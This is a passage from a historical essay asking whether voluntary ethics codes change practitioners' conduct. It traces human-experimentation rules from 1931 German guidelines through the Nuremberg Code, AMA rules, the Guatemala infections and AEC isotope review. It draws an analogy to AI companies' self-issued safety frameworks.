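# Do voluntary ethics codes change what practitioners do? Human-subjects research from 1947 to 1981 and AI companies' safety commitments

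## The Nuremberg Code and how to tell whether a code changes conduct

The Nuremberg Code is a list of ten principles for experiments on human beings. Three American judges set it out at Nuremberg on 19 August 1947, in their judgment on 23 defendants, nearly all doctors, accused of murder and torture in medical research on concentration-camp prisoners. The code begins, "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." In the United States, binding federal regulation of such research did not begin until 1974. During those 27 years, doctors, government agencies and the military declared much the same principle, but they differed greatly in what they did to make sure people followed it.

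That makes the period a test of whether a code by itself changes what people do. A code is a written statement of how the members of a profession or an organisation should act. The same question now arises for frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general AI models. Since 2023 they have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities each company will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. A company that writes its own rule may also be the only party able to see whether it kept the rule, as doctors who experimented on patients in 1950 often were.

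### The Doctors' Trial and the ten points

The trial opened on 9 December 1946 and ran until the following July. Shuster (1997), in *Fifty Years Later*, counts 32 witnesses for the prosecution, 53 for the defence and 1,471 documents. The court acquitted seven defendants and convicted sixteen, sentencing seven to hang and nine to prison terms of ten years to life.

Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for NMT 1* (1947) reproduces the judgment and the charges, which cover eleven groups of experiments. At Dachau, doctors kept prisoners in tanks of ice water for up to three hours and infected healthy inmates with malaria to test drugs on them. At Buchenwald, they infected people with spotted fever only to keep the virus alive, and over 90 percent of them died. The judges found that the prosecution had proved the crimes substantially as alleged and that no subject in the record had consented.

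The defence lawyers had argued that researchers in other countries, including the United States, also ran dangerous experiments on prisoners, and cited malaria studies in an American penitentiary. In *Reassessing the Influence of the Nuremberg Code on American Medical Ethics*, Moreno (1997) thinks this argument deeply impressed the judges. They decided to write down the conditions under which an experiment on a person is permissible, and they took much of the wording from two American doctors who had helped the prosecution.

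Point 1, by far the longest, sets out the conditions for valid consent. The person must have the legal capacity to consent and be free to refuse, without force, fraud, deceit or pressure. The person must also understand enough to make a real decision, so before accepting consent, the experimenter must explain the experiment's nature, length, purpose and method, the discomforts and dangers to expect, and the possible effects on the subject's health. People now call this informed consent.

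The judges then gave everyone who "initiates, directs or engages in the experiment" a duty to ensure the quality of the consent. The duty is personal, and no one may delegate it "with impunity". A professor who designs a study therefore remains responsible for consent even after asking a junior colleague to obtain it, and the colleague who gives the injection is responsible too.

The other nine points are shorter. The expected results must be useful to society and unobtainable by any other method (point 2), and the experiment must build on animal studies and knowledge of the disease (point 3). The experimenter must avoid unnecessary suffering (point 4). Nobody may run an experiment if there is prior reason to expect death or disabling injury, "except, perhaps," where the doctors also serve as subjects (point 5). The risk must never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem (point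 6). Points 7 and 8 require proper facilities and qualified scientists. Under point 9, subjects may end the experiment if they reach a physical or mental state in which continuing seems impossible to them, which is narrower than a right to leave for any reason. Under point 10, the scientist in charge must be ready to stop if injury, disability or death looks likely.

The ten points of the Nuremberg Code mention only two kinds of people, the experimenter and the subject. The scientist decides whether to stop, using his own "good faith, superior skill and careful judgment". Someone must weigh the risk against the importance of the problem, but the judges did not say who. In practice it would be the person who wanted to run the experiment. The judges did not provide for an inspector, a committee, or anyone to approve an experiment before it started. The phrase "with impunity" implies a penalty,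 but they gave no one the task of imposing it on later researchers.

This was deliberate, or at least the judges knew where they were stopping. They wrote that their concern was with requirements that helped them determine criminal guilt, and that going further would take them beyond their "sphere of competence". They had an occupying army to gather evidence against the 23 defendants and a prison to carry out the sentences, but a doctor in Boston in 1948 faced no such enforcement. Fifty years later, Shuster wrote that no nation had adopted the whole Code as law and no major medical association had adopted it as its ethics. She also calls its influence on human-rights law and medical ethics profound, and cites the inclusion of informed consent in a United Nations covenant of 1966. Both can be true, because a principle can be copied from one document to another for decades without anyone learning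 whether doctors follow it.

### Four levels of change

Whether a code "worked" therefore depends on which effects one counts. A declared principle (any stated rule of conduct, whoever issued it) can make a difference at four levels.

A rule that surgical teams must count their sponges before closing a wound can have several effects. Surgeons may learn the rule. The hospital may adopt it and print it in the staff manual, then set up a procedure, with a form and a nurse to fill it in. And the team may actually count the sponges, so that fewer are left inside patients. Only the last of these is a change in conduct, and it is the one patients care about. If the nurse ticks the box without counting, the hospital has paper compliance, meaning that the forms exist but conduct hasn't changed.

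These levels do not always depend on one another. A careful surgeon may have counted sponges for twenty years before anyone wrote the rule down. An organisation can also adopt a rule that the people it governs have never heard of, as happened in one of the earliest American cases.

### Who issues a rule and who can check it

In April 1947 the general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over the wartime atomic bomb programme, wrote to a medical researcher about experiments on patients. He required two doctors to certify in writing that each patient had understood the treatment and its possible effects and had agreed to it. In a November letter to another researcher, he required written, informed consent. Yet in January 1951 an information officer at Los Alamos, one of the AEC's own laboratories, wrote to ask what the commission's policy on human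 experiments was. Moreno takes this as a strong sign that neither letter had circulated widely.

The AEC letters were instructions from a federal agency to the researchers it paid, not a voluntary code. But a rule imposed by an authority is not necessarily stronger than one a profession or company adopts for itself, because who issued a rule doesn't determine who can check compliance. A court wrote the Nuremberg Code and an agency wrote the AEC letters, and both left compliance to the researcher. A hospital can adopt a rule voluntarily and appoint people to verify that its doctors follow it.

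In this history, an enforcement institution is a body separate from the practitioner that can see what the practitioner does and withhold something the practitioner needs, such as money, materials or permission to publish. One strong check is prior approval, which requires someone else to agree before the work may start. The practitioner then has to come forward and describe the plan, whereas without prior approval an outsider has to discover a violation and then prove it.

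Orders inside an agency belong in the test, even though they were not voluntary, because if an instruction from the agency paying researchers changes little when nobody checks, a voluntary statement would probably change no more. But doctors may take a standard from their own profession more seriously than a memorandum from Washington, in which case the voluntary rule could change conduct more than the order. Whether that happened has to be checked against the record.

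### What the surviving evidence can bear

Much of the record comes from the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE). President Clinton appointed its fourteen members in January 1994 to investigate reports that the government had paid for unethical radiation experiments decades earlier. They were private citizens, most of them experts in medicine, ethics, law or history. The committee's *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* covers the years from 1944, when researchers planned the first known experiment of interest, to 1974, when the federal regulations came in. The committee could see documents that were still secret, and its staff and the agencies reviewed hundreds of thousands of documents and identified nearly 4,000 experiments.

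The great majority of these experiments cannot be treated as a data set, because ACHRE found only fragments of information about them, usually without the subjects' names or doses. For some, only a title on an agency's list survives, as ACHRE explained in its volume on sources. Most of the papers of the AEC programme that distributed radioactive isotopes to researchers after 1946 had disappeared. An index to three decades of federal research abstracts was on magnetic tape that the Smithsonian's technicians could no longer read. In the preface to the full *ACHRE Report*, the committee adds that some of the remaining summaries at the federal health department did not make clear whether the subjects were people or animals. The committee could not review everything, so it chose case studies from eight categories, including plutonium injections, research on prisoners and research on children that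 could not benefit them.

Missing consent forms are not enough, on their own, to establish that doctors did not ask for consent. A doctor may have asked aloud, or a records office may have later thrown the forms away.

ACHRE tried to fill the gap with interviews. Starting in October 1994, its staff spoke to 22 senior physicians who had done clinical research and two people who had been administrators in the 1950s at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency. The staff picked physicians who were leaders in their fields or had written with some sensitivity about research ethics, so the group probably knew more about the Nuremberg Code than the average investigator did. They were also recalling events from some forty years earlier, and public expectations of doctors had changed completely since then. Both facts would tend to make their accounts too favorable,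 so an admission that colleagues experimented on patients without asking is stronger evidence than a recollection that everybody behaved well. The historian Susan Lederer, who led the project, told ACHRE's *Public Meeting* (1995) that the interviews "do not stand alone" and that historians must combine them with the documents. Her colleague Jon Harkness reported that the answers about Nuremberg varied "wildly".

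Surveys have a different weakness. People's reports about themselves reflect what they know and think more than what they do. In the 1990s, ACHRE surveyed almost 1,900 patients about research and checked their answers against medical records, because patients may not know whether they are in a study. It also reviewed the paperwork of 125 research projects then under way. Such a review can show whether a consent form is clear, but not what the doctor said while the patient was signing.

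The scandals are the best-known part of this history and the least representative. The plutonium injections led to ACHRE's appointment, but most of the experiments it identified used radioactive tracers in amounts similar to those that researchers use today. Most of the tracer studies were on adults and probably caused no physical harm. Anyone who judged the period by its scandals would badly overestimate the injuries but be less wrong about consent, because ACHRE concluded that doctors in the 1940s and 1950s commonly used patients as research subjects without their knowledge. Scandals are also decent evidence that a norm existed. The historian David Rothman, in *Strangers at the Bedside*, answers the defence that research ethics was then too undeveloped for investigators to have known better by asking why, in that case, outsiders shuddered when they read about the experiments.

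The President asked ACHRE to judge whether the experiments met the standards "that prevailed at the time" and "that exist today", which is a question about blame. Its findings on who knew which rule came out of that work, and nobody designed them to measure the effect of a code.

### The missing comparison

Even if every file had survived, the archives could not show whether the Nuremberg Code changed conduct, because no one can observe what American researchers would have done without it between 1947 and 1974. One researcher who had worked with healthy volunteers told ACHRE's interviewers that he and his colleagues had not needed Nuremberg because they were already doing what it required. If he was right, the Code had no effect on his conduct, even though he complied with it fully.

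Comparing the years before 1947 with the years after does not solve this problem. Nobody counted how often researchers asked for consent in either period, and too much else was changing. Federal funding for medical research grew rapidly after the war, and with this funding, doctors began to build a new kind of career by publishing experiments. Several of the physicians ACHRE interviewed thought this had altered how their colleagues treated patients. A rise or fall in consent after 1947 would therefore not prove whether the Code worked.

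A better approach is to compare settings from the same years where people had declared the same principle but arranged different checks. The NIH offers one such pair. In its own research hospital, which opened in the early 1950s, groups of colleagues reviewed proposed experiments, but the agency made no systematic effort to impose this practice on the outside researchers it funded. Even this comparison needs care, since a hospital that sets up a review may have had more scrupulous staff to begin with. Some other pairs differ in much more than the checks. Researchers asked healthy volunteers for consent far more often than they asked patient-subjects, the sick people they studied while treating them. But ACHRE traced consent from healthy volunteers back at least to Walter Reed's experiments at the turn of the century, whereas research on patients took place within a long tradition of trusting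 the doctor to know best.

The most telling contrast may be within the government's own radiation research. ACHRE reported that officials and researchers worked to keep the risks of experiments low "with substantial success", especially with radioisotopes, but found little evidence that they had rules or practices for asking patients for consent. These were the same agencies in the same years, so differences in scruples between institutions cannot explain the gap. But the comparison has another weakness, because an outsider can read a dose off a form but cannot as easily check a conversation about consent.

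## 1931 to the 1950s: written rules and actual practice around the Nuremberg trial

On 28 February 1931, sixteen years before the Nuremberg judgment, the German Interior Ministry issued fourteen guidelines that required doctors to get consent before experimenting on people. In several respects they were stricter than the Nuremberg Code. The ministry never withdrew them, so they were still formally in force when doctors were freezing prisoners at Dachau.

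### Germany's guidelines of 1931

The English text in *German Guidelines on Human Experimentation* distinguishes "innovative therapy", treating a particular patient by a method whose effects are not yet well known, from "scientific experimentation", using such a method purely for research. In both cases the doctor had to weigh the likely harm against the benefit, test the method on animals first where possible, and obtain unambiguous consent from the patient or a legal representative after explaining what he proposed to do. He could try a new treatment without consent only in an emergency, when he could not get it in time. The ministry banned any experiment that lacked consent, involved a dying person, or endangered someone under 18. Doctors were not to exploit a patient's poverty, and they had to write a report on each case stating that the patient had received the relevant information and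 agreed.

These rules covered hospital patients, whom the Nuremberg judges barely considered, but did not provide for anyone outside the hospital to check on the doctor.

Prussia, the largest German state, had already tried a rule of this kind. *The Ethical Governance of German Physicians, 1890-1939* (Dingwall and Rozelle, 2011) describes how the dermatologist Albert Neisser injected nine women and girls with serum from syphilis patients in 1892 without asking them. Four later developed syphilis. After newspapers took up the story, a disciplinary court fined him, and in December 1900 the Prussian ministry told the heads of clinics to forbid non-therapeutic interventions on anyone who had not given informed consent. The heads of clinics, some of them among the worst offenders, were also responsible for enforcing the rule. The ministry's commission looked for violations in the medical journals,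 considered six cases, found them all harmless and stopped working in 1913.

The argument started again in 1928, when Julius Moses, a doctor and Social Democratic member of parliament, used the newspapers to accuse hospitals of experimenting on the poor. According to Reuland's *Menschenversuche in der Weimarer Republik* ("Human Experiments in the Weimar Republic"), the Berlin journalist Arnold Hahn responded by calling for a state commission that would have to approve every experiment. Hahn had heard only vaguely of the 1900 directive and thought it was a recent order. The Berlin medical chamber, which represented the city's doctors, declared in a resolution that nobody had been harmed and that prescribed rules would bring research to a standstill. But it added that medical ethics required doctors to tell patients the purpose of such trials beforehand.

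By 1930, according to Dingwall and Rozelle, the same chamber was proposing an official regulator. Friedrich Müller of Munich, one of two main speakers at a meeting of the Reich Health Council that March, rejected the idea, arguing that it would stifle research and set German science back against its foreign competitors. The guidelines published the next year did not provide for a regulator.

Scholars still disagree about the guidelines' legal status. Some say they were binding law until 1945, and others say they were only recommendations. Dingwall and Rozelle think they worked more like a term of employment, because doctors had to sign a commitment to them when they took a job at an institution under the Health Council. A doctor who broke them would presumably have risked his job but not prosecution. The guidelines were easy to find, since a journal of continuing medical education, the *Zeitschrift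 für ärztliche Fortbildung* (1931), printed them among its official notices on 1 May.

Dingwall and Rozelle say the 1931 guidelines did not change how doctors behaved, because the profession had never accepted the values behind them. Reuland mostly agrees, but notes in his closing chapter, *Ausblick*, that Jungmann, a critic who wrote a magazine column about dubious experiments, recorded far fewer of them after 1931. Doctors may have changed their conduct, or they may have become more careful about what they published, as the Berlin chamber had urged them to be in 1928. Even so, Edmund Randerath reported in 1932 that he had injected dying patients with Thorotrast, an X-ray contrast agent. This plainly breached the guidelines, but no doctor protested.

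After 1933 there was hardly anyone left to object. Jungmann ended his column that year. Moses had to give up his journal and died in the Theresienstadt concentration camp in 1942. If the penalty for breaking the guidelines was losing a government job, it could not restrain doctors whose government wanted the experiments done, and the Nuremberg defendants included some of that government's most senior medical officials. Reuland argues that deliberately fatal experiments became possible only after constitutional government was destroyed, and that a free press would probably have prevented them. He doesn't think the camp experiments followed inevitably from earlier hospital research. If he is right, the camp experiments are weak evidence of what a written rule can do in a democracy. The two years before Hitler took power are a fairer test, but the evidence from them consists of one critic's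 tally.

### Andrew Ivy and the American Medical Association

The Nuremberg prosecutors made little use of the German guidelines. To show that the defendants had broken an accepted standard, they relied on Andrew Ivy, a physiologist whom the American Medical Association (AMA) had chosen as their adviser in May 1946. Ivy had run wartime experiments on drinkable seawater and high altitude, two subjects the Nazi doctors had studied. He was also known for defending animal research, and ACHRE's *The American Expert, the American Medical Association, and the Nuremburg Medical Trial* suggests that the AMA trusted him to look after American researchers' interests in Germany.

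Ivy met the prosecutors that summer and found them "somewhat confused" about the ethics and law of human experiments. He wrote them a 22-page report with three rules. The first required consent from volunteers who knew the hazards. The second required an experiment to build on animal work and promise results that society needed and could not get another way. The third required qualified people to do the work and avoid unnecessary suffering. It also barred experiments where there was prior reason to expect death or disabling injury, except where the experimenters also served as subjects. Ivy wrote that these standards were "well established by custom, social usage and the ethics of medical conduct".

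The judges later took five of the Code's ten points, plus important parts of the first, almost word for word from this list. They may have got them from Ivy's testimony, the prosecution's closing speech or an April 1947 memorandum by the American army psychiatrist Leo Alexander, which repeated much of Ivy's wording. Moreno credits Alexander with two contributions of his own.

Ivy also gave the report to the AMA, whose ethics committee reduced it to three requirements: voluntary consent, earlier animal tests, and proper medical protection and management. The House of Delegates, the AMA's governing assembly, adopted them on 11 December 1946, two days after the trial opened. The committee's chairman told the delegates that the Nazi doctors had violated standards already inherent in the association's principles of 1847. This is hard to believe, since the 1847 code told patients to obey their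 doctors promptly and did not mention experiments. Jay Katz, a physician who taught law at Yale and served on ACHRE, argues in *The Nuremberg Code and the Nuremberg Trial* (1996) that the judges drew mainly on legal ideas because the medical codes of the time had not dealt with consent.

About 70 percent of American doctors belonged to the AMA, and each of its 126,835 members received the journal that carried the new rules. But the editors printed the rules in small type among other business in the minutes of a long meeting. ACHRE thought only an exceptionally diligent reader, or one with a special interest in ethics, would have found them. Some people did hear of them, including the Los Alamos information officer who wrote in 1951 to ask about the Atomic Energy Commission's policy on human experiments. He had the impression that it resembled the AMA's.

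In June 1947 Ivy testified that American doctors were guided by these principles. When a judge asked about the rest of the civilised world, he answered that its principles were "identical, according to my information". Fritz Sauter, a defence lawyer, then asked whether the rules had existed in print in America before December 1946. Ivy said they had not, and that they were "understood only as a matter of common practice". He also admitted that the AMA had acted because of his work on the trial. He twice brought up the German guidelines of 1931 himself, as evidence that German doctors had known similar principles, but the prosecutor did not pursue the subject either time.

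The judges believed him. Before listing the ten points, they wrote that "All agree" on certain basic principles, according to the transcript at Harvard Law School Library. A court can have good reason to put an unwritten custom into words, so their decision to write the principles down is only weak evidence that no custom existed, though Moreno notes that a critic might wonder why they needed to. The more important question is whether the custom did exist, and the answer is different for healthy and sick subjects.

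### Healthy volunteers and patients

Ivy was roughly right about healthy volunteers. In 1900, while studying how yellow fever spreads, the army doctor Walter Reed gave volunteers in Cuba a written contract in English or Spanish that set out the risks and benefits. In *The Cold War and Beyond*, Lederer follows the practice through the next four decades, when it was far from universal. In 1906 Richard Strong tested a cholera vaccine on 24 inmates of a Manila prison. The vaccine contained live plague bacteria, and 13 of the men died. Investigators cleared Strong after a lengthy inquiry. When he used prisoners again in 1912, each man gave him a written statement that he was taking part voluntarily.

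Some of these researchers asked for consent partly because an outsider controlled access to the subjects. In 1933 doctors from a Denver hospital wanted to test a tuberculosis vaccine on inmates of the Colorado State Prison. They had to negotiate with the governor's office, and the state attorney general drafted the consent form. In the same year the Public Health Service, the federal government's medical service, asked for federal prisoners to help study an outbreak of encephalitis. Sanford Bates, the director of the Bureau of Prisons, refused because he did not think prisoners could consent freely. Officials in both cases could set conditions or refuse without a code of medical ethics, because the researchers needed their permission.

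Researchers who experimented on patients seldom had to persuade them to take part. The patients were already in the ward, under the care of the same doctors, and often couldn't tell an experiment from a treatment. The Public Health Service exploited this confusion in its study of untreated syphilis at Tuskegee, Alabama, which began in 1932. Its doctors told more than 400 Black men that they had "bad blood", and offered them a "special treatment" that was actually a spinal tap, done only to collect fluid for testing.

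Tuskegee was an extreme case, but according to ACHRE's *Nuremburg and Research with Patients*, doctors in late 1946 did not commonly seek patients' consent even for normal treatment, and the AMA's ethics committee did not specifically endorse informed consent as part of treatment until 1981. Ivy seems to have made no distinction between research on sick people and research on healthy people. Herman Wigodsky, who had worked under him, told ACHRE's interviewers that to Ivy "Research was research". But Wigodsky also thought the rules Ivy wrote for the trial were largely "an expression of his personal philosophy", and ACHRE doubted that the AMA's delegates would have passed them if they had explicitly covered patients.

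Nobody at the trial had a reason to raise the matter. Ivy could defend his claim with examples of healthy people who had consented, but he would have had much more trouble finding well-organised, non-therapeutic experiments in which sick patients had clearly consented.

### What the doctors remembered

Senior physicians interviewed for ACHRE's Ethics Oral History Project also recalled that researchers felt more obliged to inform healthy subjects than sick ones. The clearest difference between medical fields was that those with a tradition of using healthy volunteers, such as infectious disease, had long asked for consent, sometimes in writing. Several doctors recalled explaining something to patients, though often less than informed consent would now require. A doctor might warn a patient, as a courtesy, that a procedure would hurt, without describing the alternatives or saying that the procedure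 was for research. Others remembered colleagues who had experimented on patients without their consent and for no medical benefit to them.

Nearly all of the interviewees had known about the Nazi doctors' crimes, but most had not thought the Code meant they should change their own work. Those who explained why they had asked for consent cited personal conviction or what their families and teachers had taught them. One interviewee remembered discussing Nuremberg at length with his colleagues. Another said there had been no reason to think the Code applied to him, since the defendants were murderers and he and his colleagues were not.

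Surgeons had used consent forms since at least the 1910s and 1920s, and the ACHRE members and staff who discussed the forms agreed that the motive was fear of lawsuits. Some of the earliest research consent forms were surgical forms that researchers had hastily altered. At least part of the procedure for informed consent therefore came to research from surgery, where a doctor who skipped it could be sued.

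### A code for barbarians, or a code that didn't fit

Katz, quoted by Moreno, said that most American researchers saw the Nuremberg Code as "a good code for barbarians but an unnecessary code for ordinary physicians". Katz thought they had misread it and that the judges meant it to govern human experiments everywhere, including in ordinary hospitals.

The rival explanation is that doctors ignored the Code because it didn't suit their work. Lederer reports that many American researchers thought it unworkable because it would have ruled out experiments on children, the dying, the mentally ill and people in institutions. The Code's first point requires subjects to have the legal capacity to consent and does not provide for a parent or guardian to consent for them. Read literally, it would have barred testing a polio vaccine on children while polio epidemics were still frightening American parents.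 The World Medical Association, an international doctors' body, later tried to write a more practical code.

This is a good objection to the text of the Code but a less convincing account of how doctors behaved. A doctor who objected only to the rule about children could still have asked every competent adult for consent, and ACHRE found that doctors commonly didn't. It was also possible to write a rule that suited clinical practice. The German guidelines of 1931 had allowed for legal representatives and emergencies, and Ivy had pointed to them in open court. On this evidence Katz's argument is stronger, although his line about barbarians may overstate the Code's role. Doctors who did not ask patients before treating them were unlikely to start asking before an experiment, whatever they thought of Nuremberg.

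### Guatemala, 1946 to 1948

Neither explanation fits the Public Health Service doctors who deliberately infected people in Guatemala, because they had already shown that they could follow the rule. In 1943 and 1944, a team that included a young doctor named John Cutler exposed inmates of the federal penitentiary at Terre Haute, Indiana, to gonorrhoea to test ways of preventing it. The prisoners were volunteers who heard about the risks and signed consent forms. The team ended the experiment because it could not infect them reliably enough.

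Cutler then led new experiments in Guatemala, with the cooperation of Guatemalan officials. Prisoners there could legally receive visits from sex workers. The researchers planned to expose men to disease through infected women and then see whether penicillin or other preparations protected them. When this produced too few infections, the doctors began inoculating people directly. Their subjects included soldiers, prisoners and patients in a psychiatric hospital. The US Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, which investigated the experiments in 2011, counted about 1,300 people the researchers had exposed to syphilis, gonorrhoea or chancroid. It found records of some treatment for about 700 of them, and no evidence that the researchers had obtained informed consent.

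The officials' letters show some awareness that the experiment was ethically questionable. In February 1947 a colleague wrote to Cutler that the Surgeon General, Thomas Parran, was very interested in the project and had said, "we couldn't do such an experiment in this country." That June, Cutler told his superior, John Mahoney, that the staff were telling patients that the inoculations were part of a new treatment, an explanation he called "double talk". In April 1948 another superior, Richard Arnold, wrote that he was uneasy about using psychiatric patients, who could not consent and did not know what was happening. He suggested using soldiers or prisoners instead, since they could consent. He also worried that some "goody organization" might find out and make trouble.

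These letters are better evidence of what researchers knew than any interview forty years later, because the writers were corresponding privately and had no reputation to repair. Arnold understood the principle, but he saw publicity as the danger. He did not mention the AMA, which had adopted its rules sixteen months earlier. The doctors continued their work for more than a year after the Nuremberg judgment and never published the infection experiments. The public learned of them only in 2010, after the historian Susan Reverby found Cutler's papers in a university archive.

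### Who was protected

The case also shows that knowing a rule can do little to make people follow it. Some of the same doctors worked on the same problem for the same service at Terre Haute and, a few years later, in Guatemala. They used consent forms in the American federal prison but lied in Guatemala, where they expected no one to find out. The two projects differed in other ways, including their subjects and the diseases studied, but the doctors already knew the principle of consent when they worked in Guatemala.

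The AMA's rules clearly reached one of the four levels of change, adoption by an organisation. Most members probably never read them, and the association set up no procedure to go with them. Researchers often gave healthy volunteers an explanation and a form, but they had been doing so for decades before the vote. The usual practice on the wards did not change for patients, who had the most to gain from a new rule.

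There was at least one exception. In the early 1950s the sociologist Renée Fox observed doctors on a metabolic research ward who were acutely aware of the ethical problems in experimenting on their own patients. According to Moreno, her description of the principle they followed paraphrased the Nuremberg Code. It is unknown whether they had learned the principle from the Code or would have behaved the same way without it.

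## 1947 to 1965: the Atomic Energy Commission checked radiation doses but not consent

In 1947 the AEC wanted doctors to keep radiation doses low and get patients' consent when they gave people radioactive material. It checked the dose before shipping the material but left consent almost entirely to the doctors. This is the closest thing in the record to a controlled comparison of an enforced rule with an unenforced one.

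### Carroll Wilson's two letters

The consent rule came from two 1947 letters by the AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson (not Charles E. Wilson, who became Secretary of Defense in 1953). Doctors in the wartime atomic bomb programme had injected hospital patients with plutonium to study how the body distributed and excreted it. In February 1947, two months after the AEC took over the programme, an AEC official considered whether to declassify a report on two of these patients. The report didn't say whether they had consented, and the official warned that without the right documents the government was open to a "devastating lawsuit". The AEC kept the report secret. ACHRE concluded that it did so to avoid publicity and legal liability, not to protect national security.

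Wilson sent the April letter to Stafford Warren, the wartime programme's former medical director, and the November letter to the researcher Robert Stone. Both letters required documented consent and some hope that the treatment would help the patient. Doctors had given seventeen plutonium injections before he sent these letters, and none met either condition.

In the letters, Wilson also allowed the AEC to make public only those old secret experiments that had met his conditions. The plutonium experiments had not, so the AEC kept the reports secret, and the public could not get the main one until 1971. The AEC's clearest use of its consent standard was in deciding which experiments to keep secret.

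The letters had little visible effect on new experiments. ACHRE found one document suggesting that two doctors had once signed the statement that the April letter required, but no evidence that the AEC wrote the requirement into its research contracts or routinely told its contractors about it. Even senior managers seem not to have known what the rules were. In September 1947, five months after the first letter, J. C. Franklin, who managed the AEC's operations at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, sent Wilson a list of questions, which ACHRE reprinted in its notes. He asked whether anyone would medically review radioactive material intended for patients, and what the criteria were for research that was sometimes "of no immediate therapeutic value to the patient".

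Franklin had good reason to ask, because Oak Ridge housed the AEC programme that supplied this material to hospitals and universities. The AEC did not mention Wilson's letters or their requirements in anything it sent to applicants.

### How a researcher got isotopes

A radioisotope is a radioactive form of an element. The body handles radioactive iodine or calcium much as it handles the ordinary kind, so a doctor can give someone a small amount, called a tracer, and follow it with a radiation counter. Medical researchers initially had only limited access to radioisotopes, which came from cyclotrons, according to *ACMUI History*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over this part of the AEC's work. In June 1946 the wartime bomb programme announced that it would distribute radioisotopes. By November it had approved more than 200 requests, about half of them for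 use in people.

A panel that reviewed the AEC's medical work in 1947 pointed to its "absolute monopoly" of isotopes, which were new research tools. The commission wanted doctors to use them. It supplied them free for cancer research, and Paul Aebersold, who headed its Isotopes Division, promised researchers "a minimum of red tape", as ACHRE recounts. But a researcher who wanted to give an isotope to a person needed approval from two committees.

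The applicant started at his own hospital or university, where the AEC required a local radioisotope committee with at least three members who knew about radiation safety and the medical uses of isotopes. The committees at first set priorities for scarce isotopes, but supply soon increased and they turned to safety. They often changed a researcher's plan before passing it on. In 1953, for example, the University of Chicago's committee considered a proposal to give women radioactive cholesterol in order to study their hormones. According to ACHRE, it approved only a first round, restricted to sterile women who were not pregnant and to pregnant women who were planning an abortion followed by sterilisation. The researchers could include others only if the first results suggested minimal risk.

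The application then went to the AEC's Subcommittee on Human Applications. It had four members by 1948, did most of its reviewing by mail, and met once a year to discuss general questions. The members who checked doses were researchers themselves, and not obviously more scrupulous than the applicants. One of them, Joseph Hamilton of the University of California, had written a report on one of the plutonium injections.

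The subcommittee's requirements depended on the isotope and the subject. An applicant who wanted to give healthy adults a short-lived tracer had to supply data, from animals or published work, on where it went in the body and how long it stayed. If the isotope remained in the body longer, the subcommittee normally held the dose to the limits that the independent National Committee on Radiation Protection had set for people exposed to radiation at work. It discouraged studies on healthy children, but would allow important ones that researchers could not do any other way, if the dose was "low enough to be considered harmless". Once the subcommittee approved an application, the Isotopes Division allocated and shipped the material.

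ACHRE describes in detail one investigator's application to measure children's blood volume with phosphorus-32, using between a quarter of a microcurie and one microcurie (a unit of radioactivity) per kilogram of body weight. Three of the four subcommittee members approved, and the Isotopes Division made the allocation. The fourth member's late reply reopened the question, and three of the four then decided to turn the application down. They wanted the investigator to justify doing the study in children and to stay below half a microcurie per kilogram. ACHRE reasonably saw this as evidence of the subcommittee's diligence, although a majority had accepted the higher dose until one colleague objected. ACHRE does not report that any member asked whether the parents had agreed.

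The AEC could enforce these decisions because researchers needed its isotopes. In 1949 the subcommittee dealt with Tracerlab, a private company that had used iodine-131 in a study on people without a proper review. Although nobody had been harmed, Aebersold warned the company's president, William Barbour, that another violation "should result in cessation of all shipment of radioactive materials". Losing every isotope, not just iodine, would have put Tracerlab out of business. Barbour told his employees the same month that a second violation would jeopardise the investments of several thousand new stockholders, and that he would automatically dismiss anyone who contributed to one.

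The AEC needed only a letter to make skipping the review a firing offence. It did not have to go to court or show that anyone had been injured. It is an open question whether AI companies depend on anything that an outside body could similarly withhold.

The AEC's own laboratories, some of which produced isotopes themselves, seem to have complied less consistently. Their internal order form included no question about whether the material was for use in people. In 1949 Shields Warren, the pathologist who directed the AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine, ordered the laboratories to send requests for human use to the subcommittee. When Aebersold passed this order on to Los Alamos, he acknowledged that the laboratories had not uniformly followed the procedure. Some may not have known that it applied to them. A researcher who didn't need a shipment from outside could also miss the review more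 easily.

The system had other gaps. Reviewers saw only a plan, so a doctor could still give one patient more than he had proposed, up to the amount the AEC had sent him. In 1951 the commission began letting approved institutions order some isotopes on a single yearly application, and in 1952 it extended this to certain routine medical uses. ACHRE checked the local records of the Veterans Administration and three other institutions and found that all of them had set up committees and examined risks closely, but it did not have the evidence to say whether every institution did the same.

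### Consent at the same hospitals

Researchers could complete this process without showing that the subject had agreed. The main exception was for patients close to death. In 1948 the subcommittee decided that these patients could receive larger doses because they would not live long enough for slow damage to appear. At least three doctors had to take responsibility for the work, and the isotope had to be unlikely to cause obvious injury. The patient also had to consent, but the subcommittee did not explain how a dying patient was supposed to do so.

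Massachusetts General Hospital was more careful than the government required. It set up an isotope committee in May 1946, before it had to. A seven-point policy from 1949 limited the tracer dose to 4 rep (an old unit of radiation dose) for sick adults who stood to benefit, and to 0.8 rep for children under 15. Doctors also had to test the subject's blood before giving the isotope and again 48 hours later. Yet as late as 1953, the committee's standard application form had no place for researchers to describe how they would obtain consent.

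William Sweet, a neurosurgeon, told ACHRE's staff that doctors obtained oral consent from brain-tumour patients and from their next of kin, because a patient's mental competence might later be questioned. If he remembered correctly, some doctors asked for consent without any committee requiring it. But the hospital's committee had no routine way to find out which doctors did.

Shields Warren wrote the 1949 dose policy with two others, according to ACHRE's notes. Eight months earlier, he had advised the Veterans Administration (VA) on consent. The VA was opening isotope units in its hospitals, and its advisers were discussing whether patients should sign release slips. There was a case for signatures if the units were research laboratories, but not if they were ordinary wards where patients were simply receiving treatment. Warren considered them wards. He said that the normal responsibilities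 of doctors and hospitals covered the use of isotopes, and that release slips would draw "undue and unwholesome attention" to it.

Warren did not mention Wilson's requirements, though ACHRE thought he must have known that the AEC had been discussing consent. His advice affected many people. By the VA's count, its facilities had carried out more than 2,000 human radiation experiments by 1974.

### The Fernald School

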